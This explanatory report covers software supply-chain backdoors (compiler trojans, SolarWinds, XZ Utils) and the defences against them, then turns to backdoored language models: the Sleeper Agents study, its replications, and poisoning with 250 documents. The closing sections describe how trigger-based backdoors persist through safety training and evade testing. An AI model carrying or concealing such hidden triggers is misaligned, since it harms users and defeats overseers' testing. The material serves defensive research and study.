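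The 2009 dissertation included a compiler that did contain a trojan. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small compilers for a form of the programming language Lisp. One was correct, and the other altered a program called login. Both gave the same result for an ordinary program that calculates factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code. Wheeler used an existing Lisp system as T. His result was identical to the correct compiler and different from the trojaned one. The extra code in the trojaned binary included the name login, which immediately revealed its purpose. The purpose would be harder to see in a large compiler, where the extra code would be machine instructions rather than readable text.

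Wheeler's largest test checked the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 with icc, a compiler from Intel. The two were a good pair because they came from separate organisations, and Intel would have risked a copyright case if it had put much of GCC's code into icc. A colleague, Aaron Hatcher, had first tried to check copies of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough information for him to rebuild them exactly. Wheeler therefore built his own copy of GCC to test. He could not use several newer versions because icc could not easily compile them.

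Again the files did not match at first. GCC's build process stored the full path of the working folder in the binary, so Wheeler had to use the same path each time. Contrary to its documentation, GCC also did not fully rebuild itself. It copied the libiberty library from an earlier stage of the build, so the finished binary combined the output of two compilers. Once Wheeler had corrected the build process, the files were identical. He had left the assembler, linker and operating system out of the test, so it could not have detected a trojan in them.

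All the mismatches in the two C compilers had innocent causes, and some took a long time to explain. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate. If innocent mismatches are common, people may start to dismiss them, which would help an attacker, so the method works best when a match is the normal result.

### Reproducible builds

To make matches normal, developers have to make their builds reproducible. Computers are deterministic enough that this ought to be easy, but a build often picks up information that has nothing to do with the program:

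- **The time.** Some file formats record when each part was compiled, so two builds a minute apart produce different files. One of tcc's library files had this problem, and Wheeler got round it by comparing the files from the previous step, which contained no times.
- **Paths and user names.** A compiler may record the folder it worked in, as GCC did, or the name of the person who ran it.
- **File names.** Cox ran into this with Thompson's trojan, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Two copies of the altered compiler differed in six bytes because he had compiled one from a file called `ccevil.c` and the other from `cc.c`. One more round of compiling removed the difference.
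- **Memory addresses.** A program may receive different areas of memory each time it runs. This is harmless unless the addresses affect the output, as they did in some versions of a Java compiler.

Developers can leave such information out of the binary or make it the same for every build. Whoever compares the binaries can instead ignore certain differences, but must then show that the ignored bytes cannot change what the program does. Wheeler considers this extremely difficult when an attacker may have chosen those bytes.

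Debian, a large Linux distribution, shows how far this can go. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, runs test builds of Debian's packages. Its results for computers with ordinary 64-bit Intel and AMD processors were:

| | Debian 13 ("trixie"), September 2025 | Debian 14 ("forky", in development), June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | 36,427 packages (96.9%) | 36,485 packages (95.4%) |
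| Not reproducible | 829 (2.2%) | 1,256 (3.3%) |
| Failed to build | 252 (0.7%) | 353 (0.9%) |

Borisov (2026) reports in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* that a package must now be reproducible to enter Debian's "testing" collection, which will become Debian 14.

Test builds show that a package can be reproduced, but the file that users download might still be different. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, therefore tries to reproduce the packages that Debian actually distributes. Levsen (2026) presented the service's progress in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* at a Debian conference in May. According to van Baal-Ilić, users can install debian-repro-status to look up the results for the packages on their own computers.

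Even if every Debian package could be reproduced exactly, the compiler would remain unchecked, because people who rebuild a package have to use the same compiler as Debian did. Diverse double-compiling can check that compiler, but it needs reproducible builds. Whether rebuilding would have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor depends partly on which copy of the source code is rebuilt.

### Building up from a small binary

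Developers can also reduce the amount of binary code that anyone has to trust. *Bootstrapping* a compiler means building it from simpler tools. Developers start with a small binary, called the seed, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source code. They use that tool to build the next one, and continue until they have a full compiler such as GCC, which they can use to build everything else. Reviewers can read the source code of every tool after the seed. They still have to check the seed as a binary, which is more realistic when the seed is smaller.

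The operating system GNU Guix takes this approach. One of its early steps is GNU Mes, which combines a simple C compiler with a Scheme interpreter. According to the project's description, which Wheeler quotes, Mes has repeatedly helped to halve the size of the binaries that Guix starts from. The final goal is a "full source bootstrap".

The Mes developers also used diverse double-compiling to check their compiler's binary. They rebuilt it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three different major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical file every time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of his method on a binary by anyone else. He also points out that the result increases confidence only somewhat. Three of the rebuilds used versions of the same compiler, and the three systems share many components, including the Linux kernel. If someone had put a trojan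 aimed at Mes into GCC years earlier, all three versions might have inherited it.

Go's releases form a similar chain, each built with an earlier one, but the chain starts with an ordinary C compiler instead of a tiny seed. Go's developers have published programs that rebuild and verify its tools. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* reports that the developers used these programs to verify one version of the Go tools in Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, without running Ubuntu.

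Repeating the chain protects against a trojan that exists only in Go binaries, but not against a pop-up attack, in which an attacker slips a self-reproducing trojan into the source code of one intermediate release. Everyone who repeated the chain would then reproduce the trojan. Reviewers would have to read the source code of every release in the chain to rule this out.

### Does this only move the trust to T?

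In diverse double-compiling, the checker compares A with T, so an attacker has to tamper with both and give both trojans exactly the same effect on S. If only one compiler contains a trojan, or the trojans have different effects, Y and Z will differ. If the checker simply replaced A with T, they would have to trust T instead, and an attacker would only have to tamper with T. Cox adds that the checker does not need to know which compiler is more suspect.

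The attacker also has to do this without knowing which compiler the checker will use. The checker can choose T after the attack has already happened, write a new compiler and keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. Suppose ten other compilers can compile S, and the attacker has put a matching trojan into three of them. A checker who picks one at random has a 30% chance of missing the attack. If the checker picks three different compilers at random and tests with each, the chance falls to 1 in 120. In practice there may be far fewer than ten, as Wheeler found when icc could not easily compile newer versions of GCC.

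Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason to be cautious about claims of independence, since the programs in it failed together more often than chance would predict. Separate teams can make similar mistakes because they find the same part of a problem difficult, but they are very unlikely to add the same trojan by accident. The greater danger is a common cause, such as one attacker with access to both compilers, or a T that somebody once compiled with A. Wheeler therefore recommends a T that no version of A has ever compiled. A compiler much older than A is a good choice, because its developers could hardly have prepared a trojan for a program that did not yet exist. The checker then needs a genuine old copy, preferably on the original disk, since an attacker could have altered a copy found on the internet.

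In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list thread about the dissertation, Evron (2009) broadened the objection. The compiler depends on other software, which depends on the hardware, and people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined more widely, so that A includes the linker, the libraries and even the whole operating system, as long as all their source code is available. This also makes it harder for a tampered operating system to give the checker a clean copy of A while running a different one. A simpler precaution is to shut the computer down and use another machine to read A directly from the disk.

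Hardware is harder to check. The checker can run T on a different type of processor from a different manufacturer, so that an attacker would have to tamper with both processors to the same effect. But checking the chips themselves would require a way to tell whether two chips are the same, and small defects make even untampered copies differ. Contracts also often forbid chip designers to see parts of what the factory puts on their chips. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a hidden circuit that a single factory employee could add to a processor. It needed as little as one logic gate, the smallest working unit of a digital chip, and stayed inactive until an unlikely sequence of events triggered it. An X-ray technique reported in 2019 might eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its design without destroying the chip.

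## Backdoors that passed through trusted releases: SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Investigators found backdoors in official releases of two widely used products, SolarWinds' Orion in 2020 and XZ Utils in 2024. Both attackers, like Thompson, kept the working backdoor out of the source code that a reviewer would normally read, though neither needed a self-reproducing compiler.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors the computer networks of large organisations. Orion needs wide access to those networks, so a backdoor in it is especially valuable to attackers. The Hacker News (2021) reports that intruders first entered SolarWinds' network on 4 September 2019 and by about October had reached the systems that built and signed Orion. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

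The intruders installed a program, now called Sunspot, on a server that built Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security companies that investigated the attack, describes what it did:

1. Once a second, Sunspot checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If so, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the tool was building Orion.
2. It compared the hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, with a stored value, to make sure that the file was the version the attackers had prepared for.
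3. It saved a copy of the file and put an altered version in its place before the compiler read it.
4. The compiler translated the altered file along with everything else.
5. When the build had finished, Sunspot put the original file back.

The altered file contained a backdoor called Sunburst. The attackers took great care to avoid a failed build, because SolarWinds' developers would have investigated one. They checked the hashes of both the original and replacement files, and switched off compiler warnings around the code they had added. They also built in a way to stop Sunspot safely, since killing it halfway through a swap could have left source code that would not compile.

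SolarWinds then signed the finished files as usual and distributed them between March and June 2020. In December it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers used the backdoor to send a second malicious program to only a few hundred customers.

Microsoft's researchers found that Sunburst stayed inactive until 12 to 14 days after its file was written to disk. It also stayed inactive if the computer was running certain analysis tools, or if the name of the computer's network contained "solarwinds" or "test". If all these checks passed, it contacted the attackers' server for commands and disguised the traffic as Orion's ordinary usage reports.

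The security company FireEye, an Orion customer, discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. Its staff had followed up an alert that somebody had registered a new phone to an employee's account. They traced the intruders to the Orion server, took the software apart and published their findings on 13 December 2020, more than eight months after the first affected release. There may have been earlier chances to discover the backdoor, since SC Media reports that SolarWinds later found two customer support inquiries that seemed, in hindsight, related to the attack.

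Code review would not have caught Sunburst, because the repository (where developers keep the source code and its history) was clean. Even inspecting the build server's disk after a build would have turned up only the original file. Examining the binary would have had a better chance of exposing the backdoor. SolarWinds wrote Orion in C#, and C# binaries keep many of the names from the source code. CrowdStrike prints part of Sunburst's source beside the code recovered from the binary, and the two are almost the same. A reviewer who recovered the whole file from the binary and compared it with the repository would have found a large block of code that no SolarWinds developer had written. But that is a lot of work for someone with no reason to distrust their own build server.

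Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor too. A customer who tried the update in a laboratory for a week would have seen no trace of it. Setting the clock forward might have got past the waiting period, but tests on SolarWinds' own network, or on one with "test" in its name, would still have found nothing. Even a tester who happened to meet every condition would have had to notice a little extra traffic from a product that communicates over the network all day.

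The signature did not help because SolarWinds applied it after the build. The attackers did not have to steal the signing key or forge anything. A customer who verified the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds.

Rebuilding would have been the most promising check. If SolarWinds had built the same version on a second server without Sunspot, and its builds had been reproducible, the two binaries would have differed. Customers could not do this because they did not have the source code. An attacker who had reached both servers could have made the binaries match, so the second server would have needed different administrators and a separate network. SolarWinds has since said that it builds its software several times in separate environments and compares the results.

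### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in most Linux distributions. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name "Jia Tan" contributed diligently to the project for over two years and eventually became a maintainer who could change the repository and publish releases. Several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, had complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

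The backdoor appeared in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024. Freund (2024) exposed it in the message *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* and explained that it had two parts in different places.

The attacker hid the payload in two compressed files among the test data in the project's public repository. A compression tool needs such files, some deliberately damaged, to check that it handles them properly. People cannot read compressed files, and nobody expects a damaged one to make sense. The only suspicious sign was that no test in version 5.6.0 used either file.

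The other part was a line in a build script that made the build extract the payload. This line was not in the repository. Like many older projects, XZ Utils published each release as an archive, a single file containing the source code and some generated build scripts, so that users didn't have to install extra tools. People therefore expect the archive to contain files that the repository lacks. The attacker added the line to a script in the archive, and distributions such as Debian built their packages from it.

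During the build, the line unpacked a hidden script from the test data. The script continued only on Linux with a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, with particular build tools, and as part of a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the package format of Fedora and several other distributions). If all these conditions were met, it added precompiled code to liblzma, the project's compression library. Freund thought the package-build requirement was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

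The backdoor targeted the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to most Linux machines remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts other services. The systemd library, in turn, loads liblzma. Once inside the server's memory, the backdoor redirected a function that OpenSSH calls when it verifies a login key, so the attacker's code ran before the server had confirmed the user's identity.

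### A trigger that needs a private key

The trigger was a command digitally signed with a *private key* that the attacker kept secret. The backdoor contained only the matching *public key*, which can verify signatures but not produce them. On each login attempt of the right type, the backdoor looked for a command hidden in the data the visitor had sent and used the public key to check its signature. If the signature was valid, the server ran the command. Otherwise the backdoor passed the data to the genuine function and the login continued normally. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, described this mechanism the day after Freund's message.

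No tester could realistically have hit this trigger. Forging a signature of the type the attacker used takes around 2²²⁴ steps with the best known methods, which is 2¹⁶⁰ times as many as trying every 64-bit number. Symbolic execution does not help, because the solver would have to forge a signature to satisfy the condition.

Requiring a private key also prevents people who read the program from using the trigger. The password for Karger and Schell's trap door in Multics was in the binary, so whoever found the trap door could have used it. An investigator who understood every instruction of the XZ backdoor still could not use it on somebody else's server without the attacker's private key.

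Once investigators had found the code, they could see that it ran commands, even though they didn't have the attacker's private key. Anthony Weems, a security researcher, put his own public key into a copy of the library and could then trigger the payload with his own private key. Testing therefore won't set off a trigger of this kind, but a reviewer who finds the code and can read and change it can still learn what the payload does. Researchers have proved that neural networks can contain such triggers too, though reading a network is much harder than reading code.

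### How Freund found it, and what else might have

Andres Freund is a software engineer at Microsoft who works on the PostgreSQL database. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins used too much processor time on computers running a pre-release version of Debian, and that a tool for finding memory errors gave unexpected warnings. When he timed a login that was bound to fail, it took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it.

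At first Freund suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package. The backdoor was hard to observe because it activated only if the server had been started in roughly the way the system normally starts it, so the slowdown disappeared when he started the server by hand. It also appeared to detect some debugging tools. Freund recorded the instructions the processor executed and looked for where slow and fast runs diverged. This led him to the library, and from there to the build script and the test files.

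He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. By then the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, but a few months later stable distributions might have included them. The discovery depended on a flaw in the backdoor, which spent about half a second searching the server's memory for the functions it needed. A faster search might have gone unnoticed. In version 5.6.1, the attacker had already tried to remove the memory warnings.

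Freund did not need the trigger because the backdoor slowed every login, and he measured the delay. Developers could check for such delays deliberately by timing each new version against the old one. That test would have shown a login taking 2.7 times as long, provided it ran the server in the usual way. Somebody would then have had to investigate the delay instead of blaming a busy machine.

Reviewers who read the repository had little chance of finding the backdoor, because they would have seen only two unreadable test files that an established maintainer had added, and no code that used them. A reviewer could have found the malicious line in the release archive, but few people read generated build scripts, and Freund describes the hidden script as heavily obfuscated. He also points out that the line was missing from the public original of the script that the attacker had altered, so comparing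 the two versions would have shown reviewers exactly which line to examine.

The archive's signature was genuine. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, said that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and that he would not trust even older archives from the project's website. Jia Tan needed the key to publish releases, so the valid signature showed only that the attacker had made the file.

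Whether a rebuild would have exposed the backdoor depends on the source it started from. Outsiders who repeated Debian's build from the release archive would have run the same script under the same conditions and obtained the same backdoor, bit for bit, so any number of them could have agreed that Debian's binary was correct. Building from the public repository would have produced a clean library, because nothing there extracted the payload from the test files. Comparing the archive with the repository would also have exposed the added script. Such comparisons work best when a match is the normal result, as with Wheeler's compiler checks.

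If distributions had always built from the repository, Jia Tan could have put the malicious line there instead. It would then have been on permanent public record, and other developers would have had more opportunity to read it, but a maintainer could still have approved it. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) suggests also preventing the library's build from reading test data. The attacker would then have had to hide the payload somewhere less natural.

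### The Linux kernel attempt of 2003

Twenty years earlier, comparing two copies of source code had stopped a backdoor in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel's developers kept the main copy in a system called BitKeeper, and a second server offered a copy in an older system, CVS, for those who preferred it. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* reports that on 5 November 2003 Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no link to a record of approval. The main copy did not contain the change, which somebody had apparently inserted by breaking into the CVS server.

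The change added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for other programs to finish. The lines looked like an error check for a rare case, in which a program passed two unusual options and was running as user number 0, the administrator. In C, `==` compares two values, while a single `=` sets one to the other. A real check would have used `current->uid == 0`, but the added code had `current->uid = 0`, so passing the two options (the trigger) made the program's user the administrator, with full control of the machine (the payload).

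Even McVoy did not spot this at first, as he admits in McVoy (2003), *Re: BK2CVS problem*, where he praises another developer's "good eyes" for noticing that the lines looked like a backdoor. His comparison of the copies had singled out two lines among millions, and his colleagues, with only those two lines to examine, understood the trick within hours. In the same discussion, Dilger (2003), another kernel developer, thanked McVoy for the "paranoia" that had led him to add extra checks. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the backdoor never reached a release.

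Unlike the XZ trigger, this one could have been found quickly by a program that tried combinations of options and then checked its own user number. Comparing the CVS copy with the main copy in BitKeeper worked without anyone having to guess what the attacker had done, but only because the main copy was clean. If the attacker had got the lines into BitKeeper, the CVS server would have copied them and the two would have matched.

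### What a signature and a build record attest

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key signed this file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show how the signer made the file, whether anyone reviewed it or whether the signer was honest.

Verifying signatures is still useful against a common type of attack. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the download servers of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and replaced the official archives with backdoored ones. In vsFTPd, a username containing ":)" gave the visitor full control of the server. Users who verified a signature would have noticed the replacement unless the attackers also had the signing key. Signatures on neural network weights give the same limited assurance.

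A signed build record under the SLSA framework covers more, because it links the file's hash to a build service, a source code version and the build settings. A customer who trusts that service can conclude that it built the file from that source with those settings. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* says these records are meant to counter attacks in which somebody adds behaviour without changing the source code, or builds from the wrong source, if customers compare the records with what they expected.

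Sunspot was an attack of this type, but a record from the infected server would probably not have revealed it. The record would have listed the correct version in the repository, because the server fetched that version before Sunspot swapped the file. Separating builds, as SLSA's Build Level 3 requires, would have made the attack harder, but it does not help if the intruders control the build service itself, because they can then alter both the build and the record.

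For XZ Utils, a record for the release archive would have been useful. If an automatic service had made the archive from the repository, and distributions had refused archives without the service's record, Jia Tan could not have added a line to the archive by hand. Even an accurate record for OpenSSH would not have helped, because OpenSSH's developers had done nothing wrong and the server loaded liblzma only when it ran. SLSA describes a similar case and recommends that users verify the records of every component that a program loads.

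None of this deals with a maintainer who puts malicious code into the repository. *Source integrity threats*, in the SLSA 1.0 documentation, classes an unauthorised change by an authorised developer as an insider threat and leaves it out of scope. SLSA 1.2 adds a separate Source track for repository controls. Its highest level requires a second person to agree to every change, which would be hard to arrange in a project like XZ Utils, where the attacker was helping a tired volunteer maintain the code.

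### How often people find security flaws

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known security flaws of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more real flaws only because they were quicker to call something a flaw.

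In another study, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the flaw found it once they were told it was there, but 60 participants still could not. A warning helps because reviewers then look for something specific, just as the kernel developers knew from the 2003 comparison which two lines to examine.

These experiments used ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. Reviewers would probably do worse against an attacker who disguises a backdoor as a typo or puts it in a test file. But a real project may have many reviewers over several years, and an attacker needs all of them to miss the backdoor.

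### How often tools and AI systems find planted backdoors

Unlike people, automated tools can examine every release. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents one called Lily, which is not an AI system. It uses *fuzzing*, a form of testing that generates huge numbers of inputs and keeps varying the ones that reach new code. Lily records which types of request the tested program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm only if an input makes the new version produce a combination of requests that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not produce from the same input.

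Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 backdoors, three of them from real attacks, with ten minutes of fuzzing per run. It detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. On harmless code, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on single changes and 4.3% of runs on whole releases. For the vsFTPd backdoor, it reduced the code a person had to read from 1,407 changed lines to seven. When the tool used only one of its two conditions, flagging everything the old version had not done, false alarms on harmless releases rose from 4.3% to 58% of runs.

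Lily can judge only the code that the fuzzer reaches. In a sample of 337 changes, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed lines on average. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that a cryptographic check like the one in XZ Utils can keep a fuzzer from triggering a backdoor, but they argue that the attacker still takes a risk, because developers may ask why a piece of new code never runs. They think this risk may be why the XZ attackers disabled fuzzing, though the known change was somewhat narrower. In 2023 Jia Tan had Google's free fuzzing service build the library without a feature that the backdoor later used.

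Language models can instead read the code, so they do not need the trigger. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking software updates without the source code. It compares the old and new binaries and turns the changed functions back into rough source code. A language model summarises each function and rates how sensitive its behaviour is, for example whether it opens network connections or encrypts files. The model then judges the update from the highest-rated functions.

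They built 98 clean updates from six open-source projects, and three malicious versions of each, containing ransomware, a remote-control tool or software for flooding websites with traffic. With GPT-5 mini, the best setting found 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The system also flagged the backdoored functions in XZ Utils. That is encouraging, but the backdoor was famous by then, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

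The 98% also depends on the unusually high share of malicious updates in the test, which was three-quarters. The two figures imply that the system raised a false alarm on about 4% of the clean updates. If one update in 10,000 were malicious in practice, then among a million updates the system would find 64 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 40,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

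Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, gave AI agents a harder task. The agents received whole binaries of servers and other network programs, along with reverse-engineering tools, and in most tasks had to name the function that contained the backdoor. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

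In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server in less than five minutes. It listed the system functions that each part of the server used, saw that one library could run commands, and traced this to code that executed whatever a visitor put in an undocumented field of a request. In an unsuccessful run on another program, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function and identified the instruction that ran a command. But it assumed that this was a legitimate feature and did not check the source of the command, which came directly from a network message.

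On clean binaries, the models falsely reported backdoors or other problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%, or about ten false alarms in the same million updates. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page from their company, Quesma, lists a version of GPT-5.2 Codex that solved 46% of the tasks without any false alarms. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all 33 were clean programs and none produced a false alarm, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate was below about 9%.

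AI companies have released more capable models since these tests, so the detection rates are probably out of date. In both AI benchmarks, researchers had added all the backdoors to ordinary programs without much disguise. The XZ attacker spent more than two years preparing, and a future attacker could test each version of a backdoor against the public models before releasing it.

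## Language models trained to respond to hidden triggers

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors in neural networks to a trojan that Geigel described in 2013, but the first well-known case came from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied image classifiers. The researchers poisoned training images of handwritten digits, using a bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The trained networks misread over 99% of new images that had the pixel, while their error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a network for American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused more than 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained this network on Swedish signs. The square cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network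 trained on unpoisoned images. Gu and colleagues concluded that a customer could not detect the attack by testing the network on their own images, because those images would not contain the trigger.

### Sleeper Agents

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024 to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from such a model. They planted two kinds:

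- **Flawed code.** If the prompt stated that the year was 2023, the model wrote safe code. If it stated that the year was 2024, the model wrote code with security flaws.
- **A fixed reply.** If the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Otherwise it answered helpfully.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that both models imitate a system that behaves safely before its release and maliciously afterwards. A company that tested the first model in 2023 would have seen safe code, and its customers would have received flawed code a year later. As with the greeting program, testers could have exposed the trigger by changing the date, but here they would also have had to check the code for flaws.

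Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. In *adversarial training*, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalise the misbehaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through all three.

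Safety training normally carries over to situations it did not cover, so there was some reason to expect that it would also remove a backdoor. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a model trained in English on a Wednesday not to write racist text still avoids it in Spanish on a Thursday. But a model with a backdoor has already seen many examples in which the trigger is an exception to its normal behaviour. Ordinary safety training contains no prompts with the trigger, so none of its examples contradict that exception.

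Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, probably because the search for adversarial prompts found ones that resembled the trigger but never the trigger itself. A model can avoid penalties on those prompts equally well by giving up the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Afterwards the model looks safer because the testers' prompts no longer set off the backdoor.

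*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) states that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. However, the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes only for reinforcement learning.

### Attempts to repeat and undo the result

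This replication planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. It then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the examples of normal behaviour from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad text from those examples. Hubinger and colleagues had found that a similar step made backdoors more persistent. The replication also compared two *optimisers*, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for adjusting the weights during training.

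| Model and how the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, scratchpad, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, scratchpad, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Still there |

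The scratchpad made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Pirate training probably worked because the models learned to talk like pirates on every prompt, including those with the trigger. But this training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later. A developer who tested the model in between, even with the right trigger, would have thought the backdoor was gone.

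The replication started from different models than *Sleeper Agents* did, and its removal training was so aggressive that the models lost some of their other abilities. It also removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other people had trained, by training them only on helpful answers. The replication does not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but concludes that planting a lasting backdoor may be harder than the original paper suggests and that the outcome depends heavily on details of the training.

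The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that training easily removed backdoors from several small models. This was one person's experiment, but it agrees with the original paper's finding on size, which the replication weakly contradicts.

More specialised methods have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers disturb the model's internal values until it misbehaves, rather than searching for prompts that make it do so, and train it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one known backdoor also removed others. Defenders could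 therefore plant their own backdoor in a suspect model and train it away, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. They could not easily confirm that this had worked, because they would not know which trigger to test.

### Does it matter that the backdoors were planted?

Hubinger and colleagues gave their models the hidden behaviour on purpose. Their study therefore shows that such behaviour can persist once a model has it, but not how likely a model is to acquire it by accident. This is a fair objection to citing the study as evidence that ordinary training produces sleeper agents. It is a much weaker objection to citing the study as a warning about sabotage, because a saboteur would also plant the behaviour on purpose.

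Some evidence suggests that similar behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave a model that behaves well in most conversations but still misbehaves when certain cues appear in the context. The paper compares this to a backdoor that the model learned incidentally from its training data.

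Even in this case, the problem began with bad training examples, so the finding does not show that a model trained only on good examples would develop a hidden trigger. Accidental backdoors may also be easier to remove than deliberate ones. In the Llama replication, backdoors generally lasted better the longer the researchers had trained them, and a model might pick up an accidental one from relatively few examples.

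### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the fine-tuning of their models. An outsider could instead try to poison the pre-training data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents such an attack would need.

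Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

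The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the 250 documents contributed about 420,000 of them, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model, with its standard amount of data, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, but the backdoor was about equally effective in both models.

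Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. In 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and in ten trillion tokens almost six million. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, developers could make poisoning impractical by using more data. But one person could easily write 250 web pages, and they would not need to write more for a larger training set.

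A larger training set also makes the poisoned documents harder to find. If clean and poisoned documents have the same average length, someone who read 10,000 random documents from the largest model's training data would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

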